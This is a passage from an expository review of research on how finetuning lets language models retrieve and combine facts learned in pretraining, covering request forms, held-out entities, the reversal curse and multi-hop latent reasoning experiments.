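After finetuning in English, the model could also answer questions in German, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese, as long as the names stayed in English. It failed when the researchers translated the names too, so the facts were tied to the English names.

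The new wording can express a different relation from the original. Wu and colleagues had a model memorise 100 facts of the form "A is the mother of B", then finetuned it on statements, for 50 of the pairs, that the mother was abusing the child. The model produced the same claim for the other 50 pairs, and still answered ordinary questions about mothers correctly. Finetuning had apparently taught it to use the stored pairs to answer a new prompt, whether or not the result was true.

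### Practising on other facts first

In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) reversed the order by training models on request forms before teaching them the facts in the test. A request form is the wording used to ask for a fact, such as a question, a list entry or an unfinished sentence.

The researchers invented 2,000 pairs of countries and capitals and trained two copies of Pythia-410M, a small existing model, in two stages:

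1. One copy read 1,000 of the pairs only as statements, such as "The capital of A is B." The other read the same pairs as statements and in four more forms: "Capital of A: B.", a question with its answer, a short dialogue, and the command "Name the capital of A: B." Both copies read the same amount of text.
2. Both copies then received identical training on the other 1,000 pairs, written only as statements.

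Any difference on the second set of pairs must therefore come from the first stage. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers for 300 of these pairs, averaged over eight runs.

| Request | Practised statements only | Practised five forms |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of X is | 99.5 | 99.7 |
| I know that the capital of X is | 98.7 | 99.8 |
| The capital city of X is | 88.5 | 88.5 |
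| The city that is the capital of X is | 89.5 | 80.1 |
| The capital of X: | 2.4 | 99.3 |
| - Capital of X: | 0.0 | 97.7 |
| X capital: | 0.0 | 22.7 |
| X's capital is | 3.9 | 16.5 |

Both copies had learned the new capitals equally well, but only the second could give them in a list. The first still scored zero on the list form after four times as many training steps on the statements.

Neither copy was finetuned on the list form, but it differs from "Capital of A: B.", which was used in finetuning, by little more than a dash. The 97.7 percent is therefore strong evidence that the effect of finetuning carries over to new facts, but much weaker evidence that it carries over to new forms. The last two requests in the table share no two consecutive tokens with any form used in finetuning, and success on them improved little. Success on one paraphrase of the statement fell.

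The facts used for practice mattered less. When the first stage used currencies instead of capitals, accuracy on the list form and the colon-ended statement averaged 94.4 percent, compared with 98.5 percent after practice on capitals and 1.2 percent after statements alone. When the first stage paired each country with another country's capital, the average was still 68.1 percent. This result is less striking because the original pairs were fictional, so unless the model had read them, it had no information showing that the answers were wrong. Some of the drop in accuracy may also be due to the training text in this condition, which used only one request form.

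Jang and colleagues also measured how many entities the practice requires, using a design closer to the usual test. They skipped the practice in the first stage and instead wrote a few of the new facts in all five forms during the second stage. They then tested the model on other new facts that had appeared in training only as statements.

| Share of new facts written in five forms | - Capital of X: | The capital of X: |
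|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 2.4 |
| 1 percent (about 10 facts) | 12.2 | 50.8 |
| 5 percent | 38.1 | 71.8 |
| 20 percent | 74.4 | 88.0 |

When the researchers wrote 5 percent of the facts as reworded statements instead, accuracy on the list form was only 0.3 percent. The model needed examples that resembled the test requests, not just varied wording.

Training on ten facts helped much less here than training on a single fact did for Wu and colleagues, so the number of training entities a model needs is not fixed. One reason may be what the model learned in pretraining. Without any practice, Qwen2.5-1.5B got 60.3 percent on the list form, while Llama-3.2-1B got 4.8 percent and Pythia-1.4B got 4.0 percent. With practice, all three reached 99.7 percent.

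Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction-tuned Language Models are Better Knowledge Learners*, trained Llama-2 7B on documents about films from 2023. They tested it on questions about 256 of the films and used questions about the others for training. Training on all the documents and then on the questions gave 30.3 percent accuracy. Training on the questions before any documents gave only 32.5 percent. Accuracy reached 45.4 percent when the model was trained on questions together with the documents that answered them, and only then on the documents about the test films. Adding another round of questions at the very beginning raised this to 48.1 percent.

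Jiang and colleagues suggest that a model that has already learned how people ask for facts will store new facts in a way that suits such questions. Their results also suggest that this requires training on questions and documents about the same entity, which fits Allen-Zhu and Li's account of mixed training.

### The activations just before the answer

Jang and colleagues traced the failure on lists to the model's activations at the last position before the answer, which they call the context state. Using the copy trained only on statements, they took a statement and a list request about the same country and replaced the context state of the list request with that of the statement. This raised accuracy on the list form from 0 to 96.3 percent. The opposite replacement reduced accuracy on the statement form from 99.7 to 2.3 percent. Inserting random activations of the same size did not restore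 accuracy on the list form, and neither did replacing the activations at the country's name.

The model therefore had the capital stored all along, but could not produce it from the state the list request left it in. The useful part of a state taken from a statement has little to do with the particular fact stated. A state from a statement about another country's capital gave 95.1 percent, and one from a statement about a currency gave 94.6 percent.

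Much of the effect comes from the request's last word. Rewriting the list request as "- Capital of X is" gave 94.8 percent accuracy. Across 16 requests that the researchers had fixed in advance, accuracy rose with the number of final tokens that matched the training sentence, counting the country's name as one token. It averaged 2 percent with one matching token, 42 percent with two, 59 percent with three and 97 percent with four. For example, "The capital in X is" scored 89 percent, while "For X, the capital is" scored 2 percent.

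These replacements show what the model needs when it answers, and another experiment tested what matters during training. In the second stage, the training text still consisted only of statements, but the researchers shifted the context state toward the states that other request forms produce, using a shift calculated from facts outside the test. After training, they removed the shift and asked for the capitals with "The capital of X:", a form they had not used to calculate it. Accuracy was 94.3 percent, compared with 2.4 percent after ordinary training and 10.0 percent after training with a random shift.

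In the model that had practised five forms, a statement and a list request about the same country produced similar context states, so a fact learned in one state is available from the other. This is a plausible explanation of why the practice works, but it may be incomplete for stronger models. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the targeted shift raised accuracy from 48.2 to 99.3 percent, but even a random shift raised it to 72.2 percent.

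### Inferring the attribute from examples

Sometimes a model has to infer from the examples in a prompt which attribute to give. Given "Niagara Falls, Canada. Colosseum, Italy. Parthenon," it should continue with "Greece", although the word "country" never appears. Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2026) call this contextual recall. In *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers*, they studied it with 256 invented subjects, each with eight attributes.

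Researchers pretrained a small two-layer transformer on sequences made up of a subject, filler tokens and an attribute. The filler follows different statistical patterns for different attributes, much as sentences about a building's age differ from sentences about its location. The model learned the facts, but its accuracy was close to zero when the researchers removed the filler and provided only example pairs. They then finetuned it on prompts of this kind covering half of the subjects, and it also succeeded on the half left out of finetuning. Accuracy rose steadily as they included more subjects in finetuning.

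Vasudeva and colleagues posit that pretraining supplies the facts and finetuning supplies a new way of reaching them. They support this with a simpler model that they could analyse mathematically. It has two attention heads, the components that select which earlier tokens to use. One head identifies the subject and the other identifies the attribute. Together they give each possible answer u the score

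score(u) = (1 if u is a value of the requested attribute) + (1 if u belongs to the subject) − 1,

where each bracket is 0 if its condition is false. For the Parthenon, "Greece" scores 1. "Italy" is a country but the wrong one, so it scores 0, as does the year the Parthenon was built. A year that belongs to another building scores −1.

In this construction, finetuning only redirects the second head from explicit words about the attribute to the example answers in the prompt, leaving the table of subjects and their attributes unchanged. The researchers proved that a few steps of training can do this for all subjects, including held-out ones, if there are enough subjects and every attribute value occurs somewhere in the finetuning data.

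That condition can require many entities. With V equally common values and n training entities, the expected number of values that never occur is V(1 − 1/V)ⁿ. This falls below one at about 1,060 people for the 200 birth cities in bioS, and at about 750,000 people for the 67,200 birth dates. Allen-Zhu and Li's models needed far fewer people to learn to give birth dates, but their questions named the attribute, so the models didn't have to infer it from examples.

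In *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers*, Huang, Nichani and colleagues (2026) proved that the number of finetuning examples their model needs grows only polylogarithmically with the number of stored facts, meaning no faster than some fixed power of the logarithm of the number of facts. If that power were 3, going from a thousand to a million facts would require eight times as many examples. In their experiments, eight examples were often enough.

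The proof rests on strong assumptions:

- The model has one attention layer with a single head. The researchers built its store of facts by hand, so that it recalls every fact perfectly, and kept it frozen during finetuning.
- Each prompt contains two example pairs and a third subject, and the two pairs fit at most one relation.
- During finetuning, the model also receives the name of the correct relation as an intermediate step. Without this, it could not exceed an accuracy of one third.
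- Training changes only how much attention the model pays to each position in the prompt.

The last assumption largely explains why so few examples suffice. Finetuning has to find only 13 relevant numbers, six for identifying the relation and seven for producing the answer. None of these numbers is specific to one subject, so whatever the model learns from some subjects applies to the rest. A real model has enough adjustable parameters to memorise its finetuning answers instead, and the theorem does not show that it would learn the general solution. Huang and colleagues found a similar attention pattern when the model learned its store of facts in pretraining, but they leave ordinary pretrained models to future work.

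### Why these models succeeded where others failed

Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on one fixed-order biography per person, then finetuned them on 50,000 of those people. The models scored 9.7 percent on the held-out people, much worse than a model finetuned on a single fact. With 50,000 people in the finetuning data, a shortage of training entities can't explain the difference.

The format of the stored facts is a likelier reason. The facts used by Wu and colleagues and by Jang and colleagues were short, separate statements, without earlier facts to serve as clues. In the pretraining text of Vasudeva and colleagues, the subject comes before every attribute and the attributes come in random order. This closely resembles the varied biographies that gave 96.6 percent, so success would be expected. For the other two experiments, the explanation is a conjecture, because neither compared short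 statements with biographies of the same entities. It is also incomplete, since the model that memorised names and answers with nothing between them failed.

Earlier training may help too. Jiang and colleagues suggest that Llama-2 did better than Allen-Zhu and Li's models because its pretraining text already contained questions and answers. This is also conjecture. It cannot be the whole explanation, because the later Llama model that Zhang and colleagues trained on single biographies still failed on most questions about held-out people.

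In *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, Mehri and Schütze (2026) tested a third explanation more directly, though only by correlation. They asked which of an existing model's real facts can support new learning. They took 70 relations, such as the one between a place and its continent, and gave each answer an arbitrary label. If Europe's label is "crab", Paris and Munich are both labeled "crab". They finetuned models on the labels of some subjects, without mentioning continents, and tested them on held-out subjects in a new wording.

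All 11 models learned every label in the finetuning data, but their accuracy on held-out subjects varied greatly between relations. The best predictor of this accuracy was how well a probe could read the original answer from the model's activations at the subject's name before finetuning. Within each model, the correlation across relations was between 0.87 and 0.92. The model's accuracy on the original facts was a weaker predictor, with correlations between 0.63 and 0.74, so a model can state a fact reliably and still fail to use it to give the right label for a held-out subject.

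This agrees with what Allen-Zhu and Li found by probing names in their own models. But the probe is also a held-out test, because it is trained on some subjects and tested on others. Both measures may be high simply because subjects with the same answer have similar activations. From this result we can predict when finetuning is likely to work, but not whether making a relation easier to read would make it generalise. A more direct test of the first explanation would be to train one model on the facts as short statements and another on the same facts as biographies, then finetune both on the same few entities.

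### Whether finetuning teaches only a format

In 2023, Zhou and colleagues proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learned almost entirely during pre-training" and that later training mainly teaches it which format to use with its users. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) sorts the evidence into three kinds. A thousand examples can be enough to make a pretrained model follow instructions well. LoRA can adapt a model by training less than 1 percent as many parameters as the model has. A well-designed prompt sometimes works without any training. Critics answer that on many tasks, models keep improving with far more finetuning than this.

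Vergara-Browne and colleagues blame part of the disagreement on vague terms such as "knowledge", and propose measuring how much information an adaptation adds. Let C(T) be the length of the shortest program that reaches a chosen score on task T, and C(T | θ) the length of the shortest one that can also use a model with parameters θ. The model then contributes

I(T; θ) = C(T) − C(T | θ).

The hypothesis is then that C(T | θ) is small for many difficult tasks. Nobody can compute these program lengths exactly, but the length of any working program is an upper limit. For some tasks, 151 kilobytes were enough for strong performance.

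A short program doesn't by itself show that the facts came from pretraining, because a table of every answer about 50,000 people in bioS, at roughly 47 bits per person, would fit into about 294 kilobytes. Holding out entities is a more decisive test, because the finetuning data, however large, contains none of the answers about them.

Several experiments support the hypothesis. Finetuning on currencies prepared a model to answer questions about capitals, and finetuning on one fact about a book made 99 other facts available. *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning* (2024) found that LoRA finetuning mainly helps a model begin its response, while most of the content comes from pretraining. Full finetuning changed the model's word choice much more, but gave worse answers even with 326 times as many examples.

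But some of what the models learned was more than a format. Before finetuning, the model of Vasudeva and colleagues couldn't work out from examples which attribute it was being asked for. The labels that Mehri and Schütze invented were new information, even if the models used old facts to apply them. Pretraining also doesn't always leave facts in a usable format, as the results for models trained on single biographies show. And practising a request form before learning new facts changed how the model could later retrieve them, so teaching a format and storing facts are not independent.

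### Testing new entities and new wordings separately

A model can generalise to new entities without generalising to new wordings, or the reverse. An experimenter who changes both at once can't tell which change caused a failure. To separate the two, the experimenter can test both training and held-out entities in a wording used in training and in a new one, which gives four scores.

| Training entities, practised wording | Training entities, new wording | Held-out entities, practised wording | Held-out entities, new wording | What the model probably learned |
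|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | High | High | A general function that also works in other wordings |
| High | Low | High | Low | A general function tied to the practised wording |
| High | High | Low | Low | Memorised answers that it can give in other wordings |
| High | High | High | Low | Memorised answers it can give in other wordings, and a general function tied to the practised one |
| High | Low | Low | Low | Memorised answers tied to the exact question |

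A test that used only held-out entities in new wordings would give the same low score in the last four cases. Mehri and Schütze changed subject and wording together, so a low score for one relation could come from either change. This matters less for their purpose, since they compared relations that all went through the same change.

Wu and colleagues' experiment shows how much the wording can matter. After finetuning, the model gave the right answer a probability of 79 percent for held-out facts in the wording used for finetuning, but only 17 percent in new wordings, even though the second test also included the finetuning facts. Some of the difference probably arose because the new wordings were harder. The finetuning wording was short and plain, while the new ones included questions such as "Who was the one to weave words into the creation known as" followed by the title. To separate difficulty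 from novelty, an experimenter can repeat the finetuning with a different wording each time, so that every wording is familiar in some runs and new in others.

Testing a few new wordings is also not enough to estimate how well a model handles new wordings in general. After training on five forms of request, the model of Jang and colleagues averaged 72 percent on the seven requests in their main test that it had never seen, with scores ranging from 16.5 to 99.8 percent. If one treats those seven as a random sample of possible requests, the standard error of the average is about 14 percentage points, and testing more countries would hardly reduce it. The average also depends on how closely the new requests resemble those used in training, so experimenters should report the score for each request and how many of its final words occurred in training.

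## Functions that compute with stored facts

Every question so far has asked for a fact stated in the pretraining text. Carlos's biography gives his birthday as November 12, 2088, so a model that has stored the date only has to recall it. But no text the model was trained on states whether Carlos was born in an even month. To answer that, the model has to recall the month and then apply a rule to it.

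Allen-Zhu and Li call computing with stored facts "knowledge manipulation" in *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.2* (2023), a companion to their paper on storing and extracting facts. They finetuned models on four kinds of task: giving either part of an attribute or two attributes at once, classifying an attribute, comparing two people, and identifying a person from their attributes. As before, they finetuned on questions about some people and tested on the same questions about others.

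The finetuning data must apply the same function to other people, or a failure would be impossible to interpret. Allen-Zhu and Li explain this with the question of whether Joe Biden was born in an odd year. A model could answer correctly by combining the year with the rule or by recalling an answer it had read. If it answers wrongly, it may not know the year, may not know what "odd" means, or may know both but be unable to combine them. Keeping the question about Biden out of training rules out a memorised answer, and asking for his birth year shows whether the model has the fact. Finetuning on the same question about thousands of other people lets it learn the rule. If the model knows the year and still fails after this finetuning, it probably can't combine the year with the rule.

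The classification and comparison tasks used models trained on five reworded and reordered biographies of each person. These models already answer direct questions about held-out people with nearly 100 percent accuracy for birth dates and 98 percent for majors. Poor storage, which explained the failures with single biographies, therefore can't explain failures on these tasks.

### Part of an attribute

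A model that gives a person's full birth date correctly may still be unable to give the year alone. In a slide summary of their results, Allen-Zhu and Li report 100 percent accuracy on held-out people's birth dates but 20 percent on their birth years. Random guessing would be right 0.5 percent of the time, so the model has some ability to give the year alone, but it usually needs to write the month and day first. The biographies always put the month and day before the year, even when their sentences are shuffled, so the month and day were available whenever the model learned to predict a year.

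The same thing can happen with pairs of attributes. Allen-Zhu and Li pretrained a model on biographies that always mention a person's employer before the employer's city. After finetuning, the model was right 98 percent of the time when it had to name a held-out person's employer and then the work city, but only 5 percent of the time when it had to name the city first. After pretraining on biographies with shuffled sentences, the model gave both attributes almost perfectly in either order.

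### Classifying and comparing

For the other tasks, the researchers used birth months and majors. They gave each of the 100 majors an arbitrary "luckiness" number from 0 to 99, which the model could learn only from the finetuning answers. Communications is 28, for example, and Music is 99. Some questions asked for a number or its remainder after division by 5 or 20. Others asked which of two people was born later in the year, which had the luckier major, or what the difference between their numbers was.

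A learner that knew everyone's month and major would need few examples to work out these rules. If all values are equally common, it takes 37 people on average to see every month and 519 to see every major. The models were trained on far more people than that. The table gives their accuracy on held-out people when they answered immediately, by the number of training people.

| Question | Guessing | 10,000 | 25,000 | 50,000 |
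|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birth month as a number | 8.3 | 91.6 | 97.9 | 99.4 |
| Month, remainder after dividing by 6 | 16.7 | 76.4 | 91.9 | 98.2 |
| Is the month even? | 50.0 | 75.9 | 86.4 | 95.3 |
| Was A born in a later month than B? | 54.2 | 65.4 | 75.6 | 85.6 |
| Difference between two months | 8.3 | 18.8 | 46.7 | 67.2 |
| Major as a number | 1.0 | 30.1 | 79.3 | 91.7 |
| Major, remainder after dividing by 20 | 5.0 | 9.6 | 22.6 | 33.4 |
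| Major, remainder after dividing by 5 | 20.0 | 23.6 | 24.6 | 31.6 |
| Is A's major luckier than B's? | 50.5 | 52.5 | 52.2 | 53.9 |
| Difference between two majors | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The models did best when each stored value had its own answer. This pattern is clearer after correcting accuracy for guessing, as was done earlier for common answers. With 10,000 people in the training set, corrected accuracy was about 91 percent for the number of the month, 72 percent for the remainder after dividing by 6, and 52 percent for odd or even. With 50,000, it was about 92 percent for the number of the major, 30 percent for the remainder after dividing by 20, and 14 percent for the remainder after dividing by 5. Allen-Zhu and Li regard the one-to-one cases as mere rephrasing. Finetuning teaches a new name for a stored value quite easily, but is much less effective at teaching a rule that gives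 the same answer for several values.

One possible reason is that coarse answers are easy to memorise. A yes-or-no answer takes only one bit per person, so the model can fit the finetuning data without finding the rule. But this would not explain the failure on differences between majors, where the answers are much more varied.

Allen-Zhu and Li sometimes describe these results as worse than their data show. In their slides, they report 50 percent accuracy for classifying months as odd or even and call it random guessing. The lowest figure in the paper is 60.4 percent, with 2,500 training people, and accuracy reaches 95.3 percent with 50,000. They also write that ranking majors barely beats guessing even after 2.5 million examples, but accuracy in that experiment, which used a larger model and 5 million people, was 69.7 percent. Only accuracy at computing the difference between majors stayed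 near guessing, at 1.2 percent. So finetuning taught a general function for several of these tasks, although it needed hundreds or thousands of times as many examples as the rule requires.

More practice at retrieving the facts did not help much. The researchers also started from a model already finetuned to answer direct questions, such as what someone studied. With 10,000 training people, it scored 76.4 percent at classifying months as odd or even, versus 75.9 percent for the model without this practice.

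### Writing the steps out

The models did much better when they could write down the facts before answering. Writing intermediate steps like this is called chain of thought. When asked whether Anya was born in a later month than Carlos, the model would write "October; November" and then "No".

To teach this, Allen-Zhu and Li put the relevant facts before the answer in about half of the finetuning examples. With 10,000 training people, accuracy on held-out people was 94.2 percent for classifying months as odd or even and 88.8 percent for choosing the luckier major. With 50,000, accuracy was above 95 percent on all ten questions in the table. Accuracy on the difference between majors rose from 1.1 to 98.4 percent.

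Nearly all the remaining errors came from failing to recall the facts. The earlier formula for guessing, A = k + (1 − k)B, predicts the accuracy well if k is the share of months that the model writes correctly. For odd or even months, k was 91.0 percent and B is 50 percent, so the formula predicts 95.5 percent, and the actual accuracy was 94.2 percent. Computing the difference between two months requires two correct facts, so k² replaces k. With k at 78.1 percent and B at 8.3 percent, the formula predicts 64.2 percent, and the actual accuracy was 61.5 percent.

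When the model writes the month first, it recalls the fact as it would for an ordinary question, then applies the rule to text it can read. It doesn't have to compute with a stored fact, which may be why training with written steps barely improved immediate answers. After training on both kinds of example, the model scored 80.3 percent on odd or even months when answering immediately, up from 75.9. On the luckier major with 50,000 training people, its score rose from 53.9 to 55.0 percent.

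A held-out score depends on whether the model could write anything before its answer. If the model is accurate when it writes out steps, this shows that finetuning taught it a procedure that works for new people, but it may be unable to carry out that procedure without writing.

### Finding a person from the facts

In inverse search, the model must name a person from their attributes, as in "Who was born on October 2, 1996, in Princeton, studied Communications at MIT, and works for Meta Platforms in Menlo Park?" Every biography in bioS begins with the person's name, so the pretraining text never gives the attributes before the name.

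Allen-Zhu and Li finetuned models on ten versions of this question for half of the people, and accuracy on the other half was near zero. This was true even when the question listed all six attributes and asked only for a first name, of which there are 400. Varied biographies, larger models and data on 5 million people did not help, and neither did mixed training, which works well for ordinary questions.

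Some of the questions have no unique answer. With 100,000 people and 67,200 possible birth dates, even a perfect search by date alone would find the right full name only about 52 percent of the time. But the scores were far below that, and all six attributes together almost always identify one person.

In 2023, Berglund and colleagues independently reported the same kind of failure, in which a model trained on "A is B" does not learn "B is A", and named it the reversal curse. Allen-Zhu and Li attribute the failure to left-to-right training. Predicting "Princeton" after Anya's name trains the model to get from the name to the city, but not from the city to the name. Accuracy improved only when they rewrote the biographies to put some attributes before the name, and they point out that the task is then no longer an inverse search.

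Writing out steps can sometimes let a model replace an inverse search with two ordinary ones. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, could find the Bible verse before a given verse by writing down the verse's number, subtracting one and recalling the text with that number. Allen-Zhu and Li attribute this to the many copies of the Bible on the internet, in which verse numbers appear sometimes before the verses and sometimes after. They suggest adding line numbers to other important documents, or rewriting them to also state facts in reverse.

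### Larger models without written steps

In 2023, GPT-4 had similar trouble with real facts. Allen-Zhu and Li tested it on 4,779 people from Wikipedia whose birthdays it could give with 99 percent accuracy. When asked whether a person was born in an even month and limited to answering yes or no, it was right 50.7 percent of the time. It identified celebrities from their birth date, city and occupation 42 percent of the time. Given a sentence from *Pride and Prejudice*, it produced the next one 65.9 percent of the time and the previous one 0.8 percent.

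When GPT-4 compared two people's birth dates, it was right for 81.6 percent of all pairs but only 52.3 percent of pairs born between 1900 and 1910, where guessing gives up to 54.5 percent. The researchers suggest that it was trained on more examples from some periods than from others. A simpler explanation is that people born within ten years of each other are harder to put in order, while for other pairs a rough idea of when each person lived is often enough.

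GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B still got individual questions of this kind wrong in October 2024. Allen-Zhu and Li thought such failures might reflect limits that are inherent in language models and hard to overcome by scaling. Models from 2026 are much better at combining real facts without writing out the steps.

Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, tested questions in which the answer to one part is needed for the next, such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. Always giving the most common answer would score below 5 percent. These are the best scores for three models:

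| Model | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7 | 3.9 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31 | 7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60 | 34 |

No model did clearly better than guessing on four-step problems. The models did better at adding numbers from two separate facts, such as the atomic number of uranium and Euler's age at death. Gemini 3 Pro got 89.0 percent of these sums right, and Claude Opus 4.5 got 85.7 percent.

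A model that answers without written steps may still use extra computation. Greenblatt got the higher scores for Gemini and Opus 4 by appending the numbers from 1 to 300 to the question. The numbers contain no information about the answer, but the model processes each one before it replies. They raised Gemini's accuracy from 46 to 60 percent on two-step questions and from 18 to 34 percent on three-step questions. Gemini's developer interface also offered no way to turn off its hidden reasoning. Greenblatt counted any reply that showed reasoning as wrong, but some of the remaining replies may have used reasoning that the interface did not return.

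OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can manage longer chains. In *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, Subramani asked which element's atomic number equals the number of letters in the surname of the inventor Belgrade's airport is named after. Other versions of the question refer to Belgrade less directly. One starts from the last national capital down the Danube, and another from the city where Einstein was born.

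| The question starts from | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100 | 30 |
| The Danube | 70 | 0 |
| Ulm | 62 | 4 |
| Einstein's birth city | 20 | 0 |

The interface reported no hidden reasoning for any reply. This was an informal test of 24 prompts, with at least 20 replies to each, so the percentages show how reliably a model answers these particular questions, not similar questions in general. But the difference between the two models is large, and Astra did at least as well on every prompt. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* also reports a higher score for Astra, with 100 percent against GPT-5.5's 63 percent on a lookup task with up to ten steps. A lookup task may supply the facts in the prompt, though, and using supplied facts is easier than recalling them.

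A moderate amount of training does not automatically teach a model to combine facts. In *Part 4.2* of the same series, Allen-Zhu trained models with up to 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens of web text. The test gave three people's birth years and statements such as "Bob was born in the same year as Ann", then asked for Bob's birth year. With three years to choose from, guessing scores 33.3 percent. The 8-billion-parameter transformers reached about 50 percent, but they lost most of their advantage over guessing when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of unrelated text. The other models did not reliably beat guessing, even though the prompt contained all the facts they needed.

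The tests on real facts did not hold out entities. Instead, they used odd combinations of facts that nobody is likely to have written down, so the answers are unlikely to be memorised. But the pretraining text may have combined the same facts in other ways, and testing whether this matters again requires invented people.

### People who never appear in two-step text

*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports that models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, after finetuning on invented facts, failed to combine two of them without written steps. They could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one, so something about how models learn real facts apparently makes those facts easier to combine.

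In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues examined what the pretraining text contributes. They invented 100,000 people with the six attributes from bioS and gave each a friend and an enemy. A two-step question might ask where Marcus Halloway's friend was born. The model has to identify the friend, Delia Crane, without writing her name, and then recall her birth city.

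The researchers divided the people into two groups of 50,000, with friendships and enmities only within each group. Each person had five varied biographies. For one group, the exposed people, the pretraining text also included two-step statements such as "Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford." The researchers then finetuned the model on questions about three quarters of the exposed people.

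| Group | Biographies | Two-step statements | Finetuning questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37,500 exposed people | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 12,500 exposed people | Yes | Yes | No |
| 50,000 unexposed people | Yes | No | No |

They tried nine additions to the pretraining text. Some were ordinary sentences and others were triples, which state a fact in a fixed form with labels for the entity, the relation and the value. An explicit statement includes the friend's name, as in "Marcus Halloway's friend Delia Crane was born in Ashford," and an implicit one leaves it out. The table shows the results for a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters on the people left out of finetuning.

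| Addition for exposed people | Exposed, two-step | Unexposed, single facts | Unexposed, two-step |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 97 | 1 |
| Single facts as triples | 1 | 97 | 1 |
| Implicit sentences | 54 | 75 | 1 |
| Explicit sentences | 2 | 89 | 2 |
| Implicit triples | 71 | 40 | 1 |
| Explicit triples | 2 | 37 | 2 |
| Both kinds of triple | 69 | 48 | 1 |
| Both kinds of sentence | 68 | 79 | 1 |
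| Both kinds, as sentences and triples | 76 | 82 | 1 |
| All formats | 71 | 80 | 1 |

With the best addition, the model correctly answered 76 percent of two-step questions about exposed people but only 1 percent of those about unexposed people. Yet the model correctly answered 82 percent of single-fact questions about the unexposed people. If it could carry out each step that often and the two steps were independent, it would have correctly answered about 67 percent (0.82²) of the two-step questions about them.

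That estimate is probably too high, because the first step is always to find a friend or an enemy, and the model is worse at recalling those. A breakdown by attribute, whose averages match those for the unexposed people, puts recall of friends and enemies at 60 percent. The expected accuracy is then about 0.60 × 0.82, or 49 percent, which is still far above 1 percent. When Karmim and colleagues looked only at cases where the model had answered both single questions correctly, it still almost never got the two-step question right for unexposed people in any of the nine conditions.

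In three of the triple conditions, recall of single facts about unexposed people fell to between 37 and 48 percent, so missing facts may explain part of the failure there. The researchers suggest that the two-step text left too little room for biographies, which made up 30 percent of each batch. But the conditions with only implicit or only explicit sentences had the same share of biographies, and recall stayed at 75 and 89 percent. A model of the same size with Llama's architecture gives a cleaner comparison, because with implicit triples it recalled 99 percent of single facts about unexposed people. It still answered only 1 percent of the two-step questions about them, compared with 77 percent for exposed people.

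Even the 76 percent is weak evidence that the model learned to combine facts. If the pretraining text states that Marcus's friend was born in Ashford, the model can store "friend's birth city" as one more attribute of Marcus and look it up in one step. Explicit statements alone, which give the city right after Delia's name, left accuracy at 2 percent. On three-step questions, accuracy for the exposed people was only 1 or 2 percent in every condition. Karmim and colleagues similarly conclude that the model learned associations for particular people and not a reusable way of combining facts.

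The score on the unexposed people, who were held out from both finetuning and two-step text in pretraining, suggests that finetuning did not teach a general function. The 12,500 exposed people were held out only from finetuning, and their score of 76 percent might look like proof of a general function if it were reported alone. A paper that describes entities as held out therefore needs to state which stage of training excluded them and what kind of text about them was excluded.

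### Where a fact has to appear

Karmim and colleagues conclude that a model can combine facts about people only if those people appeared in two-step text during pretraining. Earlier work with symbols instead of sentences suggested the same, but a later experiment found an exception.

*Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (Venuto and Venuto, 2026) describes an earlier study by Wang and colleagues, who in 2024 trained transformers on single facts and on two-step combinations of most of those facts. The researchers kept training long after the models had learned the training data perfectly, because models sometimes begin to generalise only then, an effect known as grokking. The models learned to answer new combinations of facts that had already occurred in other combinations, but failed on facts they had seen only singly.

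Wang and colleagues traced this to where each step happens in the network. The lower layers find the middle entity, such as Delia, and the upper layers use her to look up the second fact. If the model has seen a fact only on its own, training may not have required the upper layers to store it. Similarly, Ye and colleagues (2025) found that models could answer when the first-step fact had never been part of a combination, but not when the second-step fact had never appeared in that position.

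The same explanation may apply to ordinary language models. Biran and colleagues (2024) took activations from a later layer and inserted them into an earlier one, which gave the model more layers for the second step. The models then correctly answered up to 66 percent of the questions they had previously got wrong. The explanation might also help explain an uneven result for real facts. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, found that the best models succeeded on 80 percent of questions where the middle step was a country, but only 5 percent where it was a year. Texts frequently state facts about countries, while a year more often appears as the answer, so models may get more training in using a country for the second step.

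Venuto and Venuto tested whether the missing position was the problem. They used 200 entities and 20 relations, and excluded 5 percent of the facts from all two-step examples. Then they added a second copy of each fact with a meaningless placeholder in front. This put the relation in the position of the second relation in a two-step question, without revealing the answer to any such question.

With these copies, the model reached 100 percent accuracy on combinations of the facts that it had never seen in a two-step example. Without them, accuracy stayed near zero. The researchers then removed parts of the training data to find out what was necessary:

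- When only the held-out facts had copies in the new position, the model failed on combinations of them.
- When all the other facts but only some of the held-out ones had copies, it partly succeeded.
- When there were no two-step examples at all, it failed on every kind of two-step question.

The model apparently needed two-step examples to learn the function, and the shifted copies to connect that function to the remaining facts. So neither this architecture nor transformers in general require an entity to appear in two-step text. But the experiment used a small model, and with 2,000 entities and 200 relations, accuracy was still below 100 percent and rising when training ended. The experiment also used symbols in fixed positions. Ordinary sentences have no fixed second position, so shifted copies may not work for biographies.

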